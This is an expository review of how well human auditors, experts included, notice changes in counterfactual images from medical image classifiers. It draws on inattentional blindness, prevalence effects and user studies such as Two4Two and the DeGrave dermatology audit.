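In a second task, the same people saw a small fragment of a print and had to find it in the whole. The examiners did better than novices when the fragment was useful (1.04 against 0.16), but about as well when it wasn't (−0.68 against −0.52). Robson and colleagues suggest that the results of the two tasks differed because of what the examiners knew beforehand. When they didn't know where the change would be, they had nothing to gain from concentrating on the useful regions. An auditor who searches an image pair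 for unknown differences is in the same position.

This is the best evidence that specialists can notice changes of little professional interest, but it may not apply to spurious attributes. Every patch in the experiment contained ridge detail, which examiners study in their work. A colour tint or a reflection in a photograph of a mole may be more like the scrambled prints, where experience did not help. *Change Detection*, a study of training, concludes from earlier research that experts are no better at noticing changes in general, only more familiar with the pictures in their field.

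Some experts also learn to ignore certain differences. Professional analysts of aerial photographs compare old and new views of a site, looking for new vehicles or buildings while ignoring changes in lighting and perspective. Curran, Gibson and colleagues (2009), in *Expert image analysts show enhanced visual processing in change detection*, found that analysts' brains responded differently to changed and unchanged scenes within a fifth of a second, and that this early difference was weaker in novices. But the analysts were right 98% of the time and the novices 97%, so the task was too easy to show whether the early response helps. The experiment also didn't test whether analysts overlook lighting changes when asked to report them. Dermatologists see moles under many different lamps and may have similarly learned to ignore colour casts, one of the changes that the dermatology audit needed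 to find.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In the best-known experiment on what experts overlook, reported in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices through the body, which the viewer scrolls through on a screen. Each radiologist had about three minutes for each of five scans, which contained an average of ten nodules each. The team had inserted a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices, close to a nodule. It was dark, whereas the nodules were bright.

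Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe explain that researchers use eye movements to sort misses into three types. In a search error, the viewer never looks at the target. In a recognition error, the viewer looks at it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the viewer looks for longer or returns to it but still doesn't report it. An earlier study of missed lung nodules classified about 30% of misses as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors. Getting auditors to look everywhere would therefore prevent only some of their misses.

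The team also tested 25 people without medical training, who all missed the gorilla and found fewer nodules than the radiologists did. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that expertise made people more likely to miss the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out that it doesn't clearly show that expertise helped either, because only four people in the study noticed the gorilla.

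The gorilla's colour may have made it harder to notice. In laboratory experiments, people tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while people tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. An auditor looking for darker pigment might likewise be slower to notice a pale reflection.

Doctors don't expect to see a gorilla in a lung scan, so later researchers used medically important findings instead. In one study described in the review, 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Sixty-six percent of the radiologists did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where there is no reason to look for lung nodules. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week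 predicted who would notice. In another case, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were checking an eye for melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

Two more teams hid gorillas in X-rays. In one study, between 10% and 20% of 51 chiropractic students noticed the gorilla, depending on how strongly it stood out. In the other, a survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, 34 (4.9%) reported a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart.

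The review warns that many of these studies are not clean tests of inattentional blindness. The chiropractic students were shown three gorillas, so anyone who spotted the first could have looked out for the others. Radiologists know to watch for incidental findings, so the breast mass was not wholly unexpected. For an audit, the difference in instructions matters more than whether a miss counts as inattentional blindness. These doctors had a specific task and nobody asked them to list everything unusual, so their miss rates are probably too high to serve as estimates for auditors.

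In another of the reviewed studies, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible near the edge and a suture in the centre. Of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture. Auditors often have a second task too. In the dermatology audit, reviewers also had to say which copy looked more like a melanoma. If this judgement competes for attention as the counting did, reviewers would be most likely to miss differences near the edges of the picture. Organisers could ask for the differences before the diagnosis, or leave the diagnosis out.

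### When training hides a change

Expertise might even make some changes harder to notice. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. The last pair contained a gorilla. For half of each group, it was small and in an unimportant area near the edge of a print. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by the finger pressing harder.

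| Type of gorilla | Analysts who noticed it | Novices who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, near the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large, spread over the print | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference for the small gorilla could easily be due to chance, but the difference for the large gorilla was statistically significant. The analysts missed the large gorilla more often than the novices did, even though they spent about twice as long on the last pair (108 seconds against 55) and were much better at matching prints. Robson and Tangen attribute this to training, because pressure varies from print to print and analysts learn to disregard its effects.

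The large gorilla is the closest experimental parallel to a pink tint over a photograph of a mole. Both are diffuse, and both affect a property that varies with how the image was made. But the result comes from 20 analysts and 20 novices, and the analysts were about twice as old on average. The difference between the groups was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla while comparing the prints. The participants were also trying to match prints, which encourages people to ignore incidental differences, while an auditor is trying to list them.

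Other studies don't show a consistent harm or benefit from expertise. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples with a total of 1,153 people. Among experts, 56% missed the unexpected item, compared with 62% of novices. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, which is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial advantage. Whether the item was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference, which counts against a simple rule that experts notice relevant items and miss irrelevant ones.

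Results varied a great deal between samples. During a simulated traffic stop, 67% of experienced police officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42% of trainees. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a simulated operation, on average 32% of the anaesthetists and 61% of the students noticed each of two signs of trouble. The second result shows that experts can miss things that are relevant to their work.

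Experts also tend to look at less of an image, which Wu and Wolfe describe as a hallmark of growing expertise. In one study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. This is efficient for radiologists because they know where nodules are likely to be, but an auditor with the same habit could leave the background unexamined without knowing whether the classifier finds evidence there.

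Organisers also cannot rely on auditors to report accurately what they have examined. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An auditor who sincerely reports having checked the whole background may not have done so.

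### Satisfaction of search

After finding one abnormality in an image, radiologists are less likely to notice another. This effect is called satisfaction of search, after the idea that people are satisfied with the first find and stop looking. Unlike inattentional blindness, it can occur with targets the viewer fully expects. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that people who do better on vigilance tests are less prone to miss a second target.

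Counterfactual images seem likely to produce this effect, since a pair often combines an obvious clinical change with fainter ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor notices a tint in 60% of pairs where nothing else has changed, but in only 40% of pairs where the pigment has also darkened. If the pigment has darkened in 80 of 100 tinted pairs, the expected number of hits is:

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44

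The overall hit rate for the tint falls from 60% to 44%, while the hit rate for the pigment may not fall at all, because the auditor sees the pigment first. The audit would then understate the tint's importance relative to the pigment's. The tint's hit rate would fall most with a generator that nearly always changes the two together. Having auditors look at each pair twice, or showing them one attribute at a time, might reduce the drop.

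The effect could also distort comparisons between classifiers. If one classifier relies on tint alone and another on both tint and pigment, auditors may report tint more often for the first, even if both respond to it equally.

### Rare changes

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know that one might appear. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory offers one explanation by separating two things that affect a viewer's hit rate: the ability to tell a change from no change, and the willingness to report one. The usual measure of ability is:

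d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An auditor with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. An auditor who is just more willing to report changes has more hits and more false alarms, but the same d′.

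Nakashima, Komori and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Characteristics of Radiologists' and Novices' Lesion Detection in Viewing Medical Images*, measured d′ for people looking for a lesion in CT slices that appeared at a rate of ten per second. Seven radiologists had an average d′ of 2.81, and 27 novices had 1.86. Half of the sequences contained a lesion. The theory can predict what would happen with rarer targets if a viewer with the same ability tried to give as many correct answers as possible. When changes are rare, "no change" is usually the right answer, so the viewer should demand stronger evidence before reporting one. If p is the share of image pairs that contain the change, the best policy leads to these rates:

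H = Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / d′)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / d′)

The function Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The figures in the table are predictions calculated by applying the formulas to the two values of d′.

| Share of pairs with the change | Hits, d′ = 2.81 | False alarms, d′ = 2.81 | Hits, d′ = 1.86 | False alarms, d′ = 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
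| 90% | 99% | 27% | 98% | 60% |
| 50% | 92% | 8% | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 73% | 1.4% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 51% | 0.3% | 12% | 0.1% |

Even a viewer with a radiologist's ability would miss about half of the changes that occur in only 2% of pairs. Suppose a classifier responds to a ruler, and the ruler changes in 6 of 300 pairs. That viewer would report about three of the changes, and the less able viewer probably one or none. In an audit that ranks attributes by how often people report them, either result could look like noise, even though the ruler might determine the classifier's answer whenever one is in the picture.

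Frequent changes have the opposite problem. If the pigment darkens in 90% of pairs, auditors come to expect it, and the model predicts that they will often report darkening in the remaining 10%, where there is none. The audit's counts would then exaggerate the difference between common and rare attributes.

Real auditors may not follow the best policy or know how common each change is. But they may learn how common changes are as they go, and someone who has found nothing in the background of the last hundred pairs may also spend less time looking there, which would cause further misses that the formulas don't include. Organisers could counteract both tendencies by grouping pairs with unusual backgrounds instead of scattering them among hundreds of ordinary ones.

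### The case for and against specialist auditors

These findings suggest that specialists in medical audits may see clinical changes well but overlook the spurious attributes that are most important to find. Suppose a dermatologist has a d′ of 2.81 for darker pigment but only 1.86, the novices' value, for a colour tint. If the pigment changes in half of the pairs and the tint in a tenth, the formulas give predicted hit rates of 92% for the pigment and 40% for the tint. However, none of the expert studies used counterfactual images, and the d′ values in this example come from a different task.

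The main objection is that auditors know they should look for any difference. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, once people know that something extra may appear, they set aside some attention for it, and experience should then help them find it. The review cites a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of the patients in routine readings, but two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Further support comes from the fingerprint examiners who spotted changes in unimportant areas and the dermatologists who reported pinker skin to DeGrave and colleagues.

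The objection is a convincing reason not to apply the gorilla study's 83% miss rate to an audit. But the radiologists in the MRI study knew exactly what kind of lesion to look for. An instruction to find "any difference" is much vaguer and doesn't prompt a dermatologist to check the camera's colour balance. It therefore seems reasonable to expect specialists to do better than other people at spotting clinical changes, and to assume they have no such advantage with lighting, image quality or objects at the edge of the picture.

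The review suggests adding reviewers with different expectations or goals to catch errors that neither experience nor training prevents. An audit of mole photographs could include a photographer, who would notice a colour cast for the same reason a dermatologist notices pigment. Nobody appears to have tried this with counterfactual images, but organisers could test whether it helps by adding known tints to some of the image pairs and comparing how often the photographer and the dermatologist detect them.

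## Controlled tests in which the model's biases were known

Nobody has a complete list of a real medical classifier's biases, so in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues created their own images and planted the biases themselves. Their experiment is closer to a scored audit of counterfactual images than the other user tests are, and one of its results suggests that auditors need more than good eyesight.

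### Artificial animals with planted biases

The team's program, Two4Two, draws simple animals out of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. The two kinds of animal, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in the position of one pair of legs, which is closer to the middle of the body in a Peeky and further out in a Stretchy. The program represents this position as a number from 0 (fully inward) to 1 (fully outward). It can also vary the animal's colour and the background colour (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and place in the picture.

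When the leg position is between 0.48 and 0.52, an animal is equally likely to be a Peeky or a Stretchy. A classifier that uses only the legs can do no better than guess in this range, so other clues can improve its accuracy. Sixt and colleagues added a colour bias in this range by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. Colour gradually became random as leg positions became clearer.

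The researchers also planted a shape bias, but only among animals whose legs already showed which kind they were. Clear Peekies were mostly made of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of spheres, while animals with leg positions between 0.45 and 0.55 could have blocks of any shape. Shape therefore gave the classifier no information beyond what the legs provided. Background and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

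### How much each attribute mattered to the classifier

A classifier may not learn a bias that is present in its training pictures, so the team checked what theirs had learned by comparing its scores for pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute. They recorded how often the answer flipped and how far the score moved. They also fitted a straight line relating changes in the score to changes in the attribute. The last column of the table, R², gives the share of the variation in score changes that this line explains. It is near 1 if the attribute consistently moves the score in one direction and near 0 if the direction is random.

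| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in score (log-odds) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation to the side | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

In the experiment, leg position, colour and shape counted as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. But "irrelevant" meant only that an attribute had no consistent effect. Changing the background flipped the classifier's answer for some pictures, and bending the body did so almost as often as changing the blocks' shape. A participant who suspected that the background could change an individual answer would have been right about the classifier but marked wrong.

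### Counterfactual rows, sorted images and concepts

The team recruited 240 people with university degrees through an online platform and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants watched three short training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Each group then studied a different set of 50 pictures, arranged in ten rows of five.

In the counterfactual group, each row showed one animal redrawn at five levels of the classifier's score, from clearly Peeky to clearly Stretchy. The original picture served as the starting point, but participants never saw it. The team could make these rows without a separate generator because their classifier was an invertible neural network, which turns a picture into a list of features and can also turn such a list back into a picture:

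z = φ(x),  f(x) = w · z + b,  x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Here φ is the network, z is the list of features for the picture x, and the score f is a weighted sum of the features with weights w and a constant b. Adding α times the weights to the features raises the score by α(w · w), and running the network backwards gives the altered copy x′. Because the same network computes the features and produces the copy, changes in the copy can't be artifacts of a second model. Most classifiers under audit can't be run backwards.

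The second group saw unaltered pictures, sorted by the classifier's score into five columns labeled from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. This was the baseline, since anyone who can run a classifier can sort pictures by its answers. The third group saw concepts, which are patterns that a program finds in the classifier's internal activity. For each concept, participants saw example pictures with the corresponding regions highlighted.

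Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system and justified each answer in a sentence. Each correct answer earned a £0.40 bonus. Two annotators later excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. They removed 18 people from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the sorted-image group, so the counterfactual results may look slightly better than they would have with everyone included.

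### What the participants found

The table shows the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactual rows (62 people) | Sorted images (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
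| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactual rows and sorted images could easily be due to chance, but the counterfactual group did much better on colour and much worse on the background. Both of these differences were larger than the overall one and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the team had not planned these comparisons in advance.

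The counterfactual group had an average hit rate of 91% on the three relevant attributes, compared with 79% for the sorted-image group. Its average false-alarm rate on the two irrelevant attributes was also higher, at 25% compared with 17%. The counterfactual rows made people more likely to call an attribute relevant, whether or not it was. The measure of ability used for the radiologists, d′, is about 2.0 for the counterfactual group and 1.8 for the sorted-image group. This calculation is rough because it pools different people and attributes, but it suggests that only part of the higher hit rate reflects a better understanding of the classifier.

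The colour bias was hard to find in sorted images because both kinds of animal came in every colour. One participant argued that if colour were relevant, all Peekies would be one colour and all Stretchies another. Most people who expected every picture to fit such a rule missed the bias, while those who looked for a tendency coped better with exceptions. In an earlier test that used only sorted images, 49% of the 43 participants recognised that colour was relevant, compared with 86% for leg position. A single counterfactual row can reveal the tendency because the animal stays recognisably the same while its colour shifts with the score.

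The concept group did worse than guessing. More than 80% of its members said the background was relevant, and most said colour and shape were not. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so, like a heat map, it could not separate colour, shape and posture.

Sorted images have another weakness: they can make a feature look relevant when it only correlates with the class. Clear Peekies were mostly cubes, so the columns would have shown cubes at one end and spheres at the other even if the classifier had not used shape. This experiment could not expose the weakness because the classifier did use shape. The 93% who called shape relevant were right, but they would probably have given the same answer about a classifier that used only the legs. Photographs of moles sorted by a classifier's score would be misleading in the same way about any feature that tends to accompany melanoma.

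### Seeing the background change and drawing the wrong conclusion

The backgrounds in the counterfactual rows changed slightly. To measure the change, Sixt and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate each attribute from a picture. They could check the estimates because Two4Two records the true values of every picture it draws. The typical error for background colour was only about 0.01. For each counterfactual row, they took the difference between the highest and lowest estimates.

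The average shift was 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for the background. The background moved about a twentieth of the way from red to blue. Its shift varied widely between rows (standard deviation 0.044), so some backgrounds hardly changed and others changed about twice as much as the average.

In their written answers, 29 participants said they saw no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change; 12 of them took it as a sign that the background was relevant, and 9 decided it was too slight to matter.

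| | Answered "irrelevant" (correct) | Answered "relevant" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no change | 29 | 0 |
| Saw a change | 9 | 12 |

Everyone who missed the change answered correctly, while fewer than half of those who noticed it did. The group made about 13 errors on this question, so nearly all of these errors seem to have come from people who had noticed a real change. One of these participants described the background shift as "a little subtle" but present in every case.

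Suppose training had taught all 50 of these people to see the shift without changing how they interpreted it. If 12 out of every 21 still called the background relevant, about 29 people would have answered wrongly instead of 12, and accuracy would have fallen from 76% to 43%. This is only an illustration, because the people who missed the shift might have interpreted it more cautiously. But it shows how auditors could notice more changes and still judge the model less accurately.

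The nine people who dismissed the shift as too slight were right, but it is risky to dismiss changes because they are small. Even among the relevant attributes, the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. Shape changed almost as much as leg position in the counterfactual rows, although changing leg position flipped about ten times as many answers. Colour changed less than shape but influenced the classifier more. A real classifier might also respond strongly to a tint as faint as the one these participants ignored.

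Sorted images offer a better check. Almost everyone who saw them recognised that the background was irrelevant, probably because every column contained backgrounds of many colours. Auditors could use counterfactual images to find candidate attributes, then use sorted images to check whether each attribute varies with the score. No group in the experiment saw both, so the benefit of combining them is an inference. A more direct check is to change only the background and run the classifier again, as the team did to establish the true influence of each attribute.

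Of the 50 written answers, 21 (42%) mentioned a faint change in background colour. This is the closest result considered here to a hit rate for a diffuse change in counterfactual images, but it is an imperfect one. Participants were asked about the background, so they already knew where to look. Some may have seen the change without mentioning it, and in some rows it may have been too faint to see. The layout probably made the task harder too, since a shift of 0.045 across five pictures means steps of only about 0.011 between neighbours. There is also no false-alarm rate, because nobody asked participants about rows in which the background stayed constant.

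### Predicting the classifier's answer

In the *GANterfactual* experiment, Mertes and colleagues tested whether people could predict the answers of a classifier that checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. To make the counterfactual images, they trained one network to make healthy lungs look diseased and another to do the reverse. Training penalised the networks if an X-ray did not return to its original state after passing through both, or if the classifier did not give the altered copy the opposite answer. The team aimed for copies that the classifier would be certain about so that people without medical training could understand the changes. They acknowledge that specialists might find such changes exaggerated.

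The team analysed results from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each person viewed 12 X-rays with a slider that gradually changed the original image. The slider turned it into its counterfactual or, in the other two groups, into a version with a heat map. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what it was. The classifier was wrong about half of the X-rays, so participants could not predict its answers well simply by diagnosing the patients correctly.

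The counterfactual group predicted the answers more accurately than each heat-map group, by about one and a half standard deviations. However, a counterfactual image nearly reveals the answer because it is designed to produce the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier probably rated the original healthy. Someone who works this out during the first few rounds can do well on the rest without learning anything else about the classifier.

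In a later part of the experiment, which was more like an audit, participants wrote down what they thought the classifier relied on when it predicted pneumonia and when it predicted healthy lungs. They received a point for each answer that mentioned cloudiness or its absence, and half a point for contrast. The counterfactual group again did better than both heat-map groups, by 0.66 and 0.85 standard deviations. This is good evidence that lay people can describe a strong change in texture without a list of options.

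The scoring covered only cloudiness, though. Participants could earn full marks while overlooking every other change, and they lost no marks for false suggestions if they also mentioned cloudiness. The team inferred the correct answer from the training data, in which cloudy areas defined the pneumonia category. Unlike Sixt and colleagues, they did not measure the classifier's response to separate attributes, so they could not know whether it also relied on spurious ones.

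People may prefer strong changes in explanations in general. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes a study in which people edited handwritten digits that a program had misclassified, so that it would classify them correctly. Their edits were larger and more meaningful than those produced by standard methods for generating counterfactuals. This supports the choice to exaggerate changes for lay viewers, but it does not show how many faint changes they would notice.

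### Recognising and naming one change at a time

In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Google researchers tested whether people could recognise attributes shown one at a time. Their system, StylEx, trains an image generator using the classifier's output. It then tries the generator's internal controls and keeps those that change the classifier's score most. Ideally, each control changes a single attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

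In the first part of the user study, participants saw two animations of one control on the left and two animations on the right, one of the same control and one of a different control. They had to pick the animation on the right that matched those on the left. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of picture, compared with 50% for guessing. With controls selected by an older method, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time.

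People can evidently recognise a change well even when it hardly matters to the classifier. For pictures of leaves, participants matched the animations correctly about 91% of the time with either method. Yet changing the older method's top ten attributes flipped the classifier's answer for only 14.6% of the leaves, compared with 91.2% for StylEx.

In the second part, other participants watched four animations of one control and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the attribute that most influenced an age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses". The descriptions shared at least one word for all but one of the StylEx controls, compared with fewer than half of the older method's controls.

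The naming test measures agreement about the most obvious change. If an animation added glasses and also smoothed the skin slightly, everyone could write "glasses" and agreement would look perfect, even though nobody had reported the change to the skin. The researchers also limited the test to faces, cats and dogs because lay people would know what to call their features. They left out the leaves and the retinal photographs, whose features are harder to name.

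Showing attributes separately can also lengthen the auditor's job. For a classifier of cats and dogs, ten attributes were enough to flip the answer for only 25% of the images, and it took 40 to reach 94%. The study did not test whether people could still describe the changes reliably after watching dozens of animations.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) describes a later system whose tests gave participants more help. A language model suggested attributes, and an image editor added them to pictures. In one test, the researchers named the intended change, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and asked participants to rate how well the edited picture showed it. In another, participants chose the changed attribute from four options, so someone who would never have thought to look at the beak could find the answer by checking each option. The editor also failed to produce some small features,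 including a mole and a nose ring, and an auditor cannot notice a change that is missing from the picture.

### Learning to tell categories apart

Other researchers have used altered images as teaching material. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) found regions in a photograph of one bird species that would change a classifier's answer if they were replaced with regions from a photograph of another species. They showed 25 online workers ten such pairs of photographs for each of 155 pairs of species, with everything outside the chosen regions blurred. The workers then had to say which of the two species appeared in new photographs.

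They were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% and 76.7% after learning from two older methods. The advantage was much larger (82.1% against 62.8% and 64.3%) when the team chose examples in which their method was better than the older ones at matching the same body parts. People apparently learn little from comparing one bird's wing with another bird's head. An auditor's image pairs normally avoid this problem because both images show the same subject in the same position.

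With only two possible answers, these scores overstate what people had learned. If a person knows the answer for a share k of the photographs and guesses the rest, the expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 80.5% then corresponds to knowing the answer for 61% of the photographs. Some of that knowledge may not have come from the explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes an earlier bird experiment with 26 people, in which those who saw no explanations scored 71.1% and those who saw counterfactual regions scored 77.8%. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The study of 155 pairs compared three kinds of explanation but had no group that saw no explanations.

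The bird experiments also did not test how well people can find the important region of a picture, because blurring left only that region in focus.

Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, taught people with whole altered images. Their method uses CLIP, a network that summarises a picture as a list of numbers. It takes the average list for each of two categories and adds the difference between them to the list for an individual picture:

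c′ = c + ω · (average for the target category − average for the original category)

Here c describes the original picture, and ω sets the strength of the change. A diffusion model redraws the picture from c′, starting from noise recovered from the original so that the subject stays recognisable. People who trained with these images became significantly better at telling similar categories apart than people who trained with unpaired pictures. In simulations of black holes, the images also drew attention to differences that experts had not identified, such as how even the brightness of the gas wisps is. This supports the hope that altered images can reveal attributes nobody thought to look for.

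However, the edits show how the categories differ, and a classifier may use only some of those differences or rely on something else. A learner can also sort pictures correctly with a single reliable clue. The altered butterflies showed that a viceroy has a black line across its wing, which a monarch lacks, as well as a smaller head with fewer dots and scalier spots. Someone who learned only about the line could get a perfect score, but as an auditor they would report just one of these differences.

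Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, tested 26 medical students and 16 doctors. In each of 18 rounds, participants saw a real X-ray of a patient who was healthy or had pneumonia or a pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lung). They also saw two altered copies showing the other two conditions, and moved a slider towards the copy they thought showed the condition named in the question.

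The average score was 67.0%, which measures how close the slider was to the correct end, not the share of correct answers. A participant who always leaned slightly towards the correct copy would score just over 50%. Scores rose by 6.8% from the first half of the rounds to the second. The experiment had no comparison group, so participants may have learned more about the signs of disease or just become used to the task.

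Participants rated their confidence at an average of 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the more confident ones were not more accurate overall (the correlation was 0.03). Confidence did not rise as scores improved either. Audit organisers therefore shouldn't assume that the most confident auditors are the best at comparing images. More reassuringly, Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactual images raised people's confidence in their correct predictions but not in their wrong ones. Their participants learned the right answer after every X-ray, which may have helped them judge how well they were doing.

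### From these scores to an open list

Each of these tests included help that an auditor doesn't have when listing all the differences in an image pair. A question named the attribute, a blur marked the region, an animation isolated the change, or one clue was enough for a high score.

The gap between the two kinds of task could be large. Suppose an image pair contains five relevant changes, and an auditor can identify each one 95% of the time once somebody points to it. Without help, the auditor's attention reaches the most obvious change 90% of the time and each of the four fainter ones 30% of the time. The expected number of changes on the list is:

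0.95 × (0.9 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2.0

In a hypothetical example, auditors have an unprompted hit rate of about 40%, but they would score around 95% on a matching test and would also do well if asked for the most prominent change. No experiment has yet measured both the unprompted and matching rates for the same counterfactual images.

The Two4Two experiment would need only a small change to do so. Researchers could ask participants to list everything that changed along each row before showing them the questions about the five attributes. The measuring network already estimates how far every attribute moved, so researchers could calculate hit rates for changes of different sizes. Rows where the background barely changed would provide a false-alarm rate. Sixt and colleagues published their program, pictures and questionnaire, and estimated that a new study comparing one method with the sorted images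 would cost about £1,400.

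## Audits in which medical experts named the changes

Two dermatologists who reviewed counterfactual images from five skin-cancer classifiers reported changes in medical signs and also in colour and lighting. Earlier research on expert viewers had raised doubts about whether specialists would notice such changes. But nobody had a list of what the classifiers relied on, so the audit can't show how many changes the dermatologists missed. A later audit, in which pathologists reviewed altered images of tumour tissue, had the same limitation.

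### Scale and safeguards of the dermatology audit

DeGrave and colleagues audited two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD); two classifiers from academic research, DeepDerm and ModelDerm; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. They ran each one on clinical images, taken with an ordinary digital camera, and on dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. All the images showed melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes the clinical task as telling the two apart.

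The review included a photograph only if its altered copies passed the quality checks for all five classifiers. That left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 image pairs. Each dermatologist inspected every pair, which took about 24 hours at 30 minutes per 20 pairs. Using the same photographs for all five classifiers makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that if one generator produced visible flaws whenever it altered hair, for example, photographs with hair would be excluded for all five.

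Both dermatologists were co-authors, so they may have had expectations about what they would find, though blinding limited the effect.

Blinding also gives some protection against false alarms. If a reviewer imagines a pinker background in 10% of pairs, these reports should fall about equally on benign and malignant copies, and the two-to-one rule will usually discard them. The protection is weak for attributes that reviewers rarely report. If an attribute is reported only five times for a classifier, and all five reports are independent false alarms, they will still split 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 and pass the rule 37.5% of the time. With 84 such reports, the chance is about 0.2%.

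The app may also have helped the reviewers, because its form had separate categories for the lesion, the background and anything else. These categories served as reminders to consider each part of the picture, much like the cue words that helped viewers in the flicker experiments. Without such reminders, an audit might produce fewer reports about the background.

### Why the team weakened the similarity penalty

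The dermatologists could see the changes partly because the team had made them larger. The similarity penalty was one of three in the generator's training:

total penalty = L_realism + L_score + λ · L_similarity

L_similarity = |x − G(x, b)| + |x − G(G(x, c), b)|

G(x, c) is the generator's copy of picture x when the target is band c of the classifier's scores, and b is the original's band. The bars stand for the absolute difference between two pictures, averaged over the pixels in the example below. The first part of the similarity penalty penalises changes to a picture that already has the requested score. In the second part, the generator has to turn its copy back into the original, and anything it fails to restore is penalised.

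With a large λ, the generator minimizes its loss by changing very little. Suppose an edit avoids a penalty of 1 for missing the target score, but leaves an average error of 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the edited image is converted back. At λ = 100, that error adds 2 to the loss, so the edit raises the total. At λ = 3, it adds only 0.06, so the edit lowers the total.

DeGrave and colleagues started from 100, the value the method's inventors used. They lowered it step by step until they could see how the most benign and most malignant copies differed, while checking that both still resembled the original. They settled on 3 and used it for all ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type.

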